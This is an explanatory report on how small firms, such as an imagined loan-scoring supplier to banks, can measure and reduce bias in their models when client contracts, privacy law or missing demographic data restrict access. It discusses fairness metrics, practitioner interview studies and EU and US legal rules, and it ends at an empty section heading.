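# Auditing and debiasing AI models in small companies when access to data is restricted

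## What a bias audit needs and what a small company may lack

A bias audit checks whether an AI model treats groups of people unequally. Lenders, employers and courts use models to help decide on mortgages, jobs and prison sentences, and a model that learns from past decisions can repeat whatever was unfair in them. An auditor sorts the model's decisions about a set of people by group and compares the groups. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, for which the law restricts unequal treatment or people judge it unfair. A disparity is a measured difference between groups in the model's decisions or errors.

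*Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) defines an algorithm audit as an evaluation of an algorithmic system for accountability purposes, and distinguishes audits by a company's own staff, by contractors and by independent outsiders. A small company that checks its own model is formally an internal auditor, but it often has only an outsider's access to the data because someone else holds the records.

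Debiasing means changing the data, the training or the decision rule to reduce a disparity. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) presents an open-source IBM toolkit with methods of all three kinds. One of them, reweighing, changes how much each record counts in training, so that group and outcome are no longer linked. On held-out US census records, it shrank the gap between women and men in the share with a high income from about 20 percentage points to about one. The toolkit needs a protected attribute on every record, which small companies often cannot provide.

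### The loan-scoring example

An imaginary firm of 12 people sells a loan-scoring model to banks. The model scores applicants on their income, occupation, savings and debts, and the bank approves everyone above a cut-off. The firm wants to know whether its model disadvantages one group of applicants, but its contracts with the banks forbid it to export customer records.

The firm's training data are records of the past loans the model learned from, including each borrower's details and whether they repaid. Audit data are the records an auditor uses to measure disparities, and they can be different from the training data. They should preferably be records that were not used in training and that come from the people the banks now apply the model to. They must also include the protected attribute, which the training data can omit.

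An audit needs data on every group it covers, because nobody can measure how a model treats a group that is absent from the audit data. Leaving a group out of the training data, however, does not always measurably increase the model's bias against it. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, removed part or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data but kept that group in the test data, then compared how often the model recognised the truly positive cases in each group. In six of eight combinations of dataset and protected attribute, removing the whole group did not significantly widen the gap between groups. The clearest exception was sex in the Adult dataset, a standard file of US census records on income, where the gap grew from 0.08 to 0.21.

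### Four measures of disparity

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, 600 from group A and 400 from group B, and that somebody knows which of them would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Approved | 360 | 200 |
| Would repay | 400 | 240 |
| Would repay and approved | 320 | 168 |
| Would not repay | 200 | 160 |
| Would not repay but approved | 40 | 32 |

The bank approves 60% of group A and 50% of group B, so group B is the disadvantaged group. Among people who would repay, the model approves 80% in group A and 70% in group B (the true positive rate). Among people who would not repay, it approves 20% in both groups (the false positive rate). Four common measures are calculated from these rates.

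| Measure | Calculation | Result | Data needed for each applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | approval rate of B minus approval rate of A | 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10 | decision, group |
| Disparate impact ratio | approval rate of B divided by approval rate of A | 0.50 / 0.60 = 0.83 | decision, group |
| Equal opportunity difference | true positive rate of B minus true positive rate of A | 0.70 − 0.80 = −0.10 | decision, group, true outcome |
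| Average odds difference | mean of the differences in true and false positive rates | (−0.10 + 0.00) / 2 = −0.05 | decision, group, true outcome |

Equal treatment gives a ratio of 1 and differences of 0. A negative difference means group B does worse. Ceccon and colleagues subtract in the other direction, so a positive number means disadvantage. The benchmark *FairlyUncertain* (2024) mostly reports absolute differences, which have no sign. Anyone comparing two audits should first check which convention each one uses.

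The measures capture different things and can disagree. A perfect model that approved exactly the people who would repay would have an equal opportunity difference of 0. It would still approve 67% of group A and 60% of group B, a statistical parity difference of about −0.07, because a larger share of group A would repay in this example. The average odds difference can hide a disparity because its two halves can cancel out. If the original model approved 48 of the 160 people in group B who would not repay, instead of 32, the measure would be 0, but creditworthy people in group B would be no better off. Bellamy and colleagues conclude that no single measure suits every context and that choosing one requires knowledge of the subject.

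For a lender, the harder problem is learning the true outcome. In the example, the bank approves 560 people and sees that 488 repay and 72 do not. It rejects another 440, of whom 152 would have repaid, but a real bank could not know that. An auditor who dropped the rejected applicants would get a reassuring but worthless result. Everyone left in the file was approved, so both groups' true positive rates would be 100% and the equal opportunity difference would be 0. Old loans can partly solve this problem if the bank granted them under a different rule. The auditor can run the new model on those borrowers and compare its decisions with their repayments, but the result holds only for the kind of people the old rule approved.

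This is one reason the statistical parity difference is popular in credit. It doesn't require outcome data, and Ceccon and colleagues recommend it where reliable outcomes are hard to get and people want a positive decision. But it cannot distinguish a model that misjudges group B from one that correctly predicts a real difference in repayment.

Recorded outcomes can be unfair. Ceccon and colleagues simulated this by relabelling a fifth of the high-earning women in the Adult training data as low earners. The gap in true positive rates rose from 0.08 to 0.21, as much as when they removed women from the training data. They could measure this increase because they had left the test labels unchanged. A company whose audit data contain the same wrong labels as its training data would score the model as correct when it repeats those errors.

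An auditor can calculate all four measures from the counts in the first table, without seeing data on individual people. According to Zaccour and colleagues, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only such counts for each gender group when it investigated a fraud detection algorithm of the Dutch tax administration in 2021. It had no access to the model or to the data behind its predictions, but the assessment still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government. However, someone with access to the records has to produce the counts, and the records have to show which group each person belongs to.

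### The four-fifths rule

Auditors often compare the disparate impact ratio with 0.8, a threshold from 1978 US hiring guidelines. Under these guidelines, as published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, EEOC (2024), federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The loan model passes with a ratio of 0.83, but it would have failed if the bank had approved nine fewer people in group B.

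The guidelines treat the threshold as a rule of thumb. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. Where the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may consider a longer period, or results from the same procedure used in similar circumstances elsewhere. The option to use results from elsewhere suits a firm that has several client banks with few applicants each.

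The rule's official standing is now weak. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the commission planned to rescind the guidelines and projected final action for November 2026. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposed rescission has gone to the White House for review. The US Justice Department has concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. Rescission would not change Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which can make employers liable for a practice that harms one group more than others, even if they did not intend the harm.

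The 0.8 threshold comes from hiring guidelines, which have never covered lending. The US consumer finance regulator has decided that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not permit tests based on effects alone, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*. Such tests still apply to home loans under the Fair Housing Act and to other credit under some state laws, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). For the firm in the example, 0.8 is best used as a signal to look closer, and a ratio above it does not prove equal treatment.

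### Four gaps

A small company can fall short of these requirements in four ways, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

Sometimes the records exist, but access to them is restricted. The banks in the example have the applications, decisions and repayments, but the firm is not allowed to take them away. Zaccour and colleagues observe that outside auditors mostly get data on terms set by the organisation under audit, regardless of what the audit requires. The firm is in much the same position with its clients. But the measures need only counts, so a bank could run the calculation on its own computers and send the firm the totals.

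That does not help if the bank never recorded the protected attribute. *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a bank's model assesses applicants on occupation and savings, and the bank wants to know whether the model disadvantages some racial groups. Most companies' internal datasets lack protected attributes, the paper notes, because laws such as the EU's data protection regulation restrict their collection and use. If the client banks have no column for race, the firm cannot split the applicants into the groups of 600 and 400, so it cannot calculate any of the four measures even with full access to the banks' data.

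Other companies have complete records that they may use freely, but too few of them. Suppose a small lender approves 18 of 30 applicants from group A and 10 of 20 from group B. Its approval rates are 60% and 50%, the same as in the large example, but two more approvals in group B would close the gap. In samples this small, chance alone can create a disparity or hide one.

The last gap is in access to the training data, which a company may lack if it did not build the model. Suppose the firm stops training its own model and licenses one from a vendor that keeps the training data secret. The firm can still audit the model, because the bias measures depend on the model's decisions about the people in the audit data, and the firm can submit their applications and collect the scores. Auditors call this black-box access. However, the firm cannot explain any disparity it finds, because it cannot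 check whether the training data left out a group, contained unfair outcomes, or included the firm's own test records. It also cannot retrain the model on corrected data, so it is left mainly with debiasing methods that adjust decisions after the model has made them.

These gaps often occur together. A firm that licenses its model may also have clients who will not share records, and those records may not include race.

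### Why deleting the protected attribute does not remove bias

Many companies respond by withholding the protected attribute from the model, an approach known as fairness through unawareness. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of work on incomplete demographic data, gives the example of removing gender and ethnicity from résumés and describes the approach as generally insufficient. The data can still contain proxies, which are variables such as surname or neighbourhood that can be used to estimate the missing attribute. A model trained to predict repayment will use any variable that helps, so if a postcode carries information about race, the model can treat racial groups differently even without a column for race.

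Checking columns one at a time may miss some proxies for a protected attribute. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), a paper on lending, distinguishes simple proxies, where a single feature is linked to the protected attribute, from complex ones, where several features reveal it only in combination. For example, occupation, savings and postcode might together reveal a good deal about an applicant's sex or race, even if each reveals little alone.

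Ceccon and colleagues tested how well a second model could predict the protected attribute from all the other columns. In the Adult data, given one man and one woman, it could tell which was which about 93% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 69% for race in COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, and 79% for age in a German credit dataset. The income models trained on the other Adult columns still recognised high earners less often among women than among men.

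Strong proxies for a protected attribute did the most harm when the recorded outcomes were also unfair. When Ceccon and colleagues relabelled positive cases in the disadvantaged group as negative, the largest gaps between groups appeared in the datasets where the other columns most clearly revealed the protected attribute. Removing the most revealing columns one by one weakened the effect, since a model learns a bias against one group less easily when it cannot tell the groups apart.

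*Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025), however, found in simulations that leaving out the protected attribute worked better than explicit fairness corrections. The paper cautions that its data were artificial and that real lending records may contain stronger proxies. Deleting the attribute may well be enough where proxies are weak, but testing whether they are weak requires the attribute for at least a sample of applicants. A company that has deleted the column everywhere can no longer run that test.

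## What practitioners say about missing and restricted data

A company may fail to audit its model because it cannot get the records, because its staff lack the time or skills, or because nobody asked for an audit. The reason matters because letting a bank calculate disparities on its own computers helps a firm that wants the results but cannot get the data, and does little for a firm that would ignore them. Most of the evidence on why companies don't audit their models comes from interviews with people who build or manage models.

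### Startups and other small organisations in 2021

Hopkins and Booth (2021), in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, interviewed 17 people, mostly at startups, because earlier research had drawn mainly on universities and the largest technology companies. Seven were from organisations in the lowest of four resource bands, which generally meant fewer than 15 employees. Two publicly listed companies, one in shopping and one in pet care, were at the other end.

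None of the interviewees had an effective way to evaluate fairness, although 11 worried about releasing a biased model. Seven tried to prevent bias by gathering more varied data, for example from a wider range of users or several sources. Cost and uncertainty about what to collect limited these efforts. One shopping startup recommended products from only a few familiar brands, because cleaning the other brands' records was too expensive. A startup that analysed videos of dogs delayed adding new kinds of data, because each retraining could make its model worse in unpredictable ways. The listed shopping company trained its model several times and kept the best version, but the dog-video startup could not afford to.

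The chief operating officer of a medical diagnostics startup argued that working with insurance companies made its data increasingly representative. The startup took its training and test images from the same devices, which the officer believed protected it from blind spots. But a test set from the same source tends to have the same gaps as the training data, so it cannot reveal them. The startup had partners with data, which many small companies lack, but it still had no effective fairness test.

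Eight interviewees said that privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had barely affected their work. Confidentiality may still have mattered, because Hopkins and Booth asked about legislation, and a client's contract can block access where no law does. Three of the eight also said that their companies avoided collecting data that identify people, which reduces a company's privacy duties but also leaves it with fewer records for comparing groups. By contrast, the listed shopping company spent more than six months of engineering time complying with the GDPR.

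### Interviews from 2025

For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 people who had worked on AI projects in 23 countries. They did not mention fairness in their invitations, to avoid a sample of people already interested in it.

When the interviewers asked what made fairness hard to identify or apply, 12 of the 26 interviewees named problems with data. Four named unclear definitions and metrics, three named the behaviour of the models, and one named lack of time. However, only two of the quoted answers are about restricted access. A software engineer who worked on finance in Canada said that data from organisations such as banks were not visible and spoke of "40% visibility", but the paper does not explain what the percentage refers to. An AI consultant in marketing and real estate said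 the challenges were mostly about restricted access to data.

The other quoted answers describe messy or unbalanced data, or groups with too few people. An engineer in Ecuador, for example, said that a US dataset did not suit the local population and that the model kept making mistakes on Black people. Her company did not have enough data on women or people with dark skin, so it set up its own team to create and label more.

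When the interviewers asked how teams weigh fairness against performance, usability and deadlines, 16 of the 26 interviewees described leaving fairness out of the decision. Six treated it as negotiable and four put it first. Sixteen also put product features ahead of fairness, and one of them called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake". A data science manager said fairness would lose out unless it was an explicit product requirement.

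The 26 people's answers about challenges suggest that data are the main obstacle, but their answers about trade-offs suggest that most teams would not prioritize fairness even with better data.

The two people who named restricted access cared more about fairness than most. The consultant put fairness first and would extend a deadline if she could not guarantee it. The engineer put fairness ahead of new features, although Boufaied and colleagues also list him among those who left it out in favour of usability. Perhaps people mostly discover that data are restricted when they try to audit with them. Two cases are far too few to establish this, but it would also explain why studies of people who work on bias report many more problems with access.

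Few of the 26 measured disparities. Two or three used explicit fairness metrics (the paper gives both counts). The rest relied on general measures of performance or did little or no evaluation. One researcher said that a model was fair if its accuracy was above 80%. If nine in ten people belonged to group A, a model that was right for 85% of group A and only 50% of group B would pass that test, with an overall accuracy of 81.5%.

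We can learn little about small companies from these interviews because Boufaied and colleagues did not systematically record company size. Most participants worked in teams of 4 to 12 people, but a small team may belong to a large company. The researchers found no meaningful differences between roles, levels of seniority or regions, but they could not compare companies by size. They also warn that people may overstate their commitment to fairness because it is socially desirable, so the 16 who left it out may be an undercount.

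### Large companies

Large companies report many of the same problems. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people at 10 major companies, then surveyed a broader group of 267 practitioners. Many interviewees' teams could get protected attributes only for a whole region or organisation, such as a school, or could not get them at all. In the survey, 70% of those who answered the relevant question said tools for auditing without individual protected attributes would be very or extremely useful.

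A few teams had tried to audit with regional or organisational figures, but they soon gave up because they lacked time and resources. Such figures can also mislead. One interviewee who worked on tutoring software pointed out that a school's demographics do not show who uses the product if only gifted or remedial students use it. Another team, working on automated hiring, built a tool that estimated sex and ethnicity from people's names and internet addresses, but found it unreliable and decided not to use it.

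Fairness was often a low priority in these companies too. Only 21% of survey respondents said their team prioritised it a lot or a great deal, and 36% said not at all. Most interviewees said their employers did not generally reward fairness work, and they often did it in their own time.

Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2021) interviewed 38 people from 26 organisations for *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*. More than half of the interviewees (55%) worked at companies with more than 1,000 employees. Almost all of them described access to demographic data as a significant barrier. Nearly every company that collected its own data had data on gender and age, and often used it to look for bias. Few practitioners had direct access to data on race, except in employment, healthcare and some financial services.

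Some large financial institutions hid these data even from the people who built their models. A separate compliance team tested the finished models and sent back any it found discriminatory. One interviewee thought the institution kept the tests secret partly so nobody could design a model to get around them. The drawback was that the engineers learned little about how their models affected different groups.

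Outside consultants and companies that sold software to other businesses generally had very limited access to sensitive data. Some had to build models or make recommendations without seeing the client's records. The loan-scoring firm is in this position with its banks. A few interviewees found partial substitutes. Some used public datasets from a similar field, together with access to the client's system or knowledge of how it worked, to point out specific ways it could fail. One worked with the client's staff and subject experts to draw a diagram of how discrimination might arise, which helped them see where to look for bias but not how much there was.

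### How much confidentiality matters

The four interview studies recruited different kinds of people, which probably explains much of the difference in how often they report problems with access.

| Study | People interviewed | How the researchers chose them | What they reported about access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holstein and colleagues | 35 | Worked on AI products; the search targeted teams with press coverage of unfair products | Many had only group-level protected attributes, or none |
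| Andrus and colleagues | 38 | Worked on detecting bias, or knew the rules on demographic data | Almost all called access a significant barrier |
| Hopkins and Booth | 17 | Used or managed machine learning, mostly at startups | Eight said privacy law had barely affected them |
| Boufaied and colleagues | 26 | Had practical experience of AI projects | Two quoted answers mention restricted access |

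Almost everyone in the sample of Andrus and colleagues had a reason to look for protected attributes, so it is unsurprising that they had noticed the obstacles. Their answers show what a company is likely to run into once it starts an audit, but not how many companies would audit their models if the obstacles disappeared. The studies also differ in scope, because Andrus and colleagues include data that a company never collected, while the two answers in Boufaied and colleagues concern existing data that practitioners could not fully see.

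In their interviews, Andrus and colleagues found that companies often tested for bias by gender and age, which they had on record, but that most practitioners did not try to test for racial bias because they had no data on race. This contrast is the best evidence that access to data matters. Lack of skill or interest cannot easily explain it, since a team that can compare men with women can compare racial groups in the same way.

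However, access may not fully explain this contrast. Race is more sensitive than age or gender, and some companies feared that evidence of discrimination would be used against them in court if they had no clear plan for fixing it. They might have avoided the test even if they had the data. Several interviewees said it was often easier not to collect the data and not to draw attention to possible discrimination. In such cases, the data are missing partly because of the company's own priorities.

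Technical protection may not be enough to persuade a cautious data holder. Practitioners interviewed by Holstein and colleagues discussed encryption that would let protected attributes be used only for auditing. They considered it necessary, but expected that much of the difficulty would be convincing policymakers and other stakeholders that it was secure. A couple of them were interested in letting local staff, such as those in a hospital, use their knowledge of individuals to make a model fairer without revealing that knowledge to the developer.

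### How much company size matters

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. The review covers fairness, privacy, safety and explanations of AI decisions. They found that startups have more trouble than large technology companies getting support for this work. They attribute this to the pressure to survive and the fast pace of development, not to worse access to data.

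Practitioners interviewed by Hopkins and Booth described a shortage of money and staff. Seven complained that people with machine learning skills were hard to hire, and one found outside help too expensive. Another thought that a lack of resources and expertise made an organisation's products especially likely to be biased.

A company's access to the records seems to depend more on its role than on its size. Deng and colleagues describe how a provider that wants to audit its AI system may depend on the application's developer, a separate organisation that holds the sensitive data. They expect this problem to grow because companies increasingly build products from other companies' models and datasets. The loan-scoring firm cannot see its applicants' records because it is a supplier, and its contracts could still forbid it to export them if it had 1,000 employees instead of 12.

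Size could still affect what a company can do about the restriction. A large lender can afford a compliance team with special access to protected attributes, while a firm of 12 may have nobody to spare. A small supplier may also have less bargaining power with a bank. But none of the four interview studies compares small suppliers with large ones, so they do not establish how much size matters. The teams that gave up on regional data worked at major companies, so extra staff do not always solve the problem.

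### Cost, low priority and missing skills

More than 120 of the 161 studies in Deng and colleagues' review report that practitioners lack expertise, and more than 120 report that companies give responsible AI low priority. At least 81 studies must therefore report both problems, so the counts cannot show which one contributed more to the lack of audits. They only measure how often researchers encountered each problem. The review also includes Holstein and colleagues' study, so it does not independently confirm their findings.

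Some practitioners lack the skills to use fairness software well, and better access to data would not make up for this. Deng and colleagues cite several studies in which practitioners who wanted to use it did not understand the difference between measures such as disparate impact and equal opportunity. In one study, participants tried to remove bias by deleting sex from the data, which can leave proxies for sex in place. In another, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant, then picked some to justify the model.

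Cost can stop an audit even in a large company. Some of the people Andrus and colleagues interviewed had to justify bias tests by predicting gains on the company's performance targets, and the work could end if they failed to persuade their managers. At other companies, more detailed or representative data cost too much or took too long to gather. Deng and colleagues report that unreasonable time limits also hindered the fairness practitioners interviewed by Smith and colleagues (2025), even though they had dedicated testing procedures.

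A supplier also depends on its clients' priorities. One product manager in hiring software told Andrus and colleagues that customers in another country did not consider demographics important, which made it hard to interest them in debiasing. The loan-scoring firm could face the same problem, because even if the law and the contract allowed a bank to calculate approval rates by group, its staff would have to make time for the work.

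Deng and colleagues see progress. Before 2023, many practitioners had never tested for fairness, and those who had usually did so on their own initiative or after a public scandal. More recent studies describe established procedures and wider use of fairness software. In Boufaied and colleagues' interviews, however, 11 of 26 people reported no technique for promoting fairness. The findings are compatible because some of the recent studies concern fairness specialists, while Boufaied and colleagues recruited people who worked on AI in general.

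None of the four interview studies separates the effects of confidentiality, company size, cost, priority and skill. To do that, researchers could compare companies of similar size and budget that have different access to data, or follow the same companies before and after a client opens its records. If few companies ran an audit once they had the data, lack of access was not the main obstacle.

The causes also reinforce one another. A company that gives fairness low priority does not collect protected attributes, so it does not measure any disparity that might change its priorities. The practitioners Holstein et al. interviewed wanted numbers partly to convince coworkers that a problem existed. A small firm can start with a protected attribute that its client already records, such as age, and ask only for the counts in each group. This request takes little work, and the client's answer will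 help show whether the obstacle is a rule, a lack of staff or a lack of interest.

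## Finding out which rule blocks access

A bank may refuse a request for audit data because of a contract, an internal policy, privacy law or trade secrecy. Different people can lift each restriction, and lifting one leaves the others in place. For example, the bank's lawyers can agree to waive a confidentiality clause, but they cannot waive its customers' privacy rights.

### Tracing a refusal to its source

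The loan-scoring firm can start by checking its own copy of the contract for the definition of confidential information, the permitted uses and any data processing agreement, which is often an annex. If these don't explain the refusal, the firm should ask the bank in writing which clause, policy or law applies and what exactly it forbids. Even if the rule bans exporting records, the firm's staff may still be able to view them at the bank, and if it bans that too, the bank may still be able to send totals.

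The firm can then test the bank's stated reason by asking for less data. Suppose the bank cites privacy law, and the firm asks only for the numbers of applicants and approvals in two broad age bands. With several hundred people in each band, the counts identify nobody, so privacy law would not normally stop the bank from sending them. If the bank still refuses, it probably has another reason, such as lacking staff time or not wanting competitors to see its approval rates.

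| Source of the refusal | Who can lift it | What to ask for | What usually stays closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client contract or non-disclosure agreement | Whoever can sign for the bank and the firm | A written amendment allowing one audit for one stated purpose | Any other use of the records, and data the bank itself licenses from others |
| Internal access policy | The manager responsible for the policy, often in compliance or security | A bank employee who already has access runs the calculation | Individual records |
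| Privacy law | Nobody, but the bank can use permissions within the law | The fewest fields that will do, a stated legal basis, and results as counts | Records without a legal basis, and counts so small that they identify people |
| Trade secrecy | The company that owns the secret | Results that do not reveal the secret, or access under a confidentiality agreement | Source code, approval cut-offs and often training data |

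Even if a bank agrees to amend its contract with the firm, the bank's contract with a data supplier can still block access. For example, banks often buy credit histories from a credit bureau, whose licence may forbid passing them on. The firm then also needs the bureau's permission, or an audit that leaves those fields at the bank.

An internal policy is often the easiest obstacle to get around, because the bank doesn't have to change it. Andrus and colleagues found that some large financial institutions already have compliance teams that can see protected attributes. The firm can send such a team a short script to run and a blank results table to fill in.

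Trade secrecy protects information that is valuable because it is secret, provided its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. An owner can still meet this condition when sharing the information under a confidentiality agreement, so a refusal on this ground is usually a commercial choice. The firm can offer to accept only the disparate impact ratio, which does not reveal how many loans the bank approves.

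### Why a small vendor often cannot reuse client records

Under the EU's GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. The bank is the controller of its applicants' records because it chooses to score applicants and decides which of them get loans. If the bank sends each application to the firm's servers for a score, the firm is normally a processor. If the bank runs the model on its own computers and the firm never sees an application, the firm is neither a controller nor a processor.

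If the firm is a processor, it may use the records only on the controller's documented instructions. Without an instruction that covers it, the firm may not compare approval rates for men and women, even if it has thousands of applications on its servers. Removing the names and counting the rest would also need an instruction, because that is a use of personal data too. If the firm did either without one, under the GDPR it would count as the controller for that use. It would then need its own legal basis and have to inform the applicants, and it would probably have broken its contract.

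The simplest lawful solution is for the bank to instruct the firm to carry out the audit on its behalf. The bank has good reason to find out whether its lending disadvantages a group. The instruction should name the records, the calculation and the people who will receive the results. The firm also needs the bank's permission to use the results for its own purposes, such as improving the model it sells to other banks.

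Alternatively, the bank can share the records with the firm as a second controller. Both companies then need a legal basis, and the bank must check that the new use is compatible with its original reason for collecting the data. Few banks will want the extra risk when counts would be enough.

### Special categories of data

Unless an exception applies, Article 9 of the GDPR bans the use of special categories of personal data, including data on racial or ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so a bank can usually compare women with men, or older applicants with younger ones, under the GDPR's ordinary rules. It needs an exception to compare ethnic groups.

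Explicit consent is one exception, but it must be freely given, and applicants may worry that the bank will deny them the loan if they don't state their ethnicity. The bank can reduce this worry by asking after it has decided on the loan. The people who answer may still differ from those who don't, which would distort the comparison.

Estimating ethnicity from surnames probably does not avoid the ban. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data count as sensitive if they indirectly reveal a sensitive characteristic, in a case where a partner's name could reveal a person's sexual orientation. A company that estimates its customers' ethnicity from proxies should assume it needs an exception for the estimates as well.

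### The AI Act's exception for detecting bias

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. According to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider is an organisation that develops an AI system and markets it under its own name, and a deployer is one that uses the system. The loan-scoring firm is thus a provider and the bank is a deployer. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias and correct it, but the GDPR leaves the bank in control of most of the evidence the firm would need.

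The Act also contains an exception to the GDPR's ban on using special categories. The original version covered only providers of high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaced it with Article 4a, which also covers deployers of high-risk systems and both providers and deployers of other AI. They may use special categories where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that is likely to harm health or safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Six conditions apply:

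- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The company technically limits reuse of the data and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality have access, and the company controls and documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
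- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- The company's records explain why it needed these data and why other data would not do.

The extension to deployers matters more to the loan-scoring firm than its own permission does, because the bank has the applicants. The bank can now ask applicants about their ethnicity, compare approval rates and send the firm the counts. But Article 4a does not oblige deployers to look for bias, so the bank can still decline to do this.

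The ban on access by other parties makes it risky for the bank to send the firm individual records that show ethnicity. The ban may not cover a processor that works on the bank's instructions, since the GDPR's definition of a third party excludes processors. However, Article 4a uses the term "other parties", which it does not define. Until a court or regulator settles the question, it is safer to keep these records at the bank.

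Because of the condition on synthetic and anonymised data, a company that wants to use real data on ethnicity should first consider these substitutes and record why they fall short. The deletion rule could make repeated audits harder, because a bank that deletes the data after correcting one model may have to collect new data to test the next one.

Article 4a lifts only the ban on processing special categories of personal data. The company still needs an ordinary legal basis under the GDPR, and it cannot reuse a client's records without the client's agreement.

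### What became of the Digital Omnibus

Article 4a comes from the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The amendments to the AI Act are now law, but those to the GDPR are still under negotiation.

The Commission proposed extending the bias exception to providers and deployers of all AI systems. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities recommended that the exception still apply only where strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards, according to National Law Review. The final text includes both the extension and the strict necessity test. Parliament adopted it on 16 June and the Council of the EU endorsed it on 29 June, according to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July.

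The same regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems such as credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A system on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, unless public authorities are meant to use it. The firm can already use the bias exception to prepare.

The regulation also includes some relief for small and medium-sized companies:

- They can submit simplified technical documentation on a form that the Commission will provide.
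- They can meet parts of the quality management requirements in a simplified way, if they have no partner or linked companies. Previously only microenterprises had this option.
- Authorities must consider their economic viability when setting penalties.
- They get priority access to any EU-level regulatory sandbox, a supervised environment for testing AI systems, although such a sandbox would cover only certain kinds of system.

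These measures reduce paperwork, but they do not relax the six conditions or entitle a small company to a client's data. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes to the AI Act "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they mainly gave the EU more time. For access to audit data, the extension to deployers is a real change, but the relief for small companies is mostly cosmetic.

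If a firm licenses its model from a vendor and sells it in a high-risk system, the European Union's AI Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the firm needs to comply. This duty does not guarantee access to the training data. Breaching it can lead to fines. For credit scoring, the duty applies from December 2027.

The GDPR part of the package could affect audits in other ways. According to Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*, the Commission proposed that data should not count as personal for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the people the data describes. A firm that received coded records from a bank might then have been outside the GDPR. The proposal would also let companies rely on their legitimate interests, instead of consent, to train and test AI on personal data.

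The Council of the EU announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states rejected the change to the definition of personal data. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that they kept the rule on legitimate interests, and expects Parliament's position in February 2027. Any of this could still change, so a company should not yet base an audit on it.

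Even under the current definition, coded records are not always personal data for a recipient that cannot identify anyone, as the Court of Justice held in 2025. But they remain personal data for the bank, which still needs a legal basis to share them.

Some participants went further in comments dated January in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), and asked for small and medium-sized enterprises and low-risk data processing to be exempt from the GDPR as far as EU law allows. Small companies are still subject to the GDPR.

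### Race and sex in US lending and employment

US rules on collecting data on race and sex depend on the type of decision. For most consumer credit, such as car loans and credit cards, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about either. For loans to buy or refinance a main home, it requires lenders to ask about both so that regulators can check for discrimination. A firm that scores mortgages may therefore have a client with data on race, but a firm that scores car loans probably won't.

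Regulation B has an exception that lets lenders ask applicants about race and sex for a self-test, a check of the lender's own compliance. The lender must tell applicants that answering is optional, why it is asking, and that the law forbids discrimination based on their answer or refusal to answer. Few lenders used the exception, according to a paper by Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission (discussed in an article on bias testing by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals). She suspected that lenders feared the data would strengthen bias claims against them. She argued that enforcers should treat self-testing as a sign of good faith, but her view does not bind courts or other regulators.

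The regulation also protects the results of some self-tests from use against the lender, provided the lender corrects any likely violation. The consumer finance regulator has decided that the Act does not permit tests for discrimination based on effects alone. This decision makes a measured disparity a smaller legal risk for a lender under that Act, but it also gives the lender less reason to look for one.

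Federal law does not generally forbid employers from asking applicants about race or sex. But a rejected applicant could use the question as evidence of discrimination, so employers usually collect the answers on a separate form that decision-makers do not see. Under the 1978 hiring guidelines, which the EEOC plans to rescind, employers should keep records of how their selection procedures affect each group, with simpler requirements for those with fewer than 100 employees. New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools.

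Andrus and colleagues' interviews reflect this difference, since employment was one of the few fields where practitioners often had direct access to data on race. A vendor of hiring software should therefore ask whether its client already keeps these records. A vendor of consumer loan software should ask whether the client would run a self-test.

### Whether privacy law prevents fairness work

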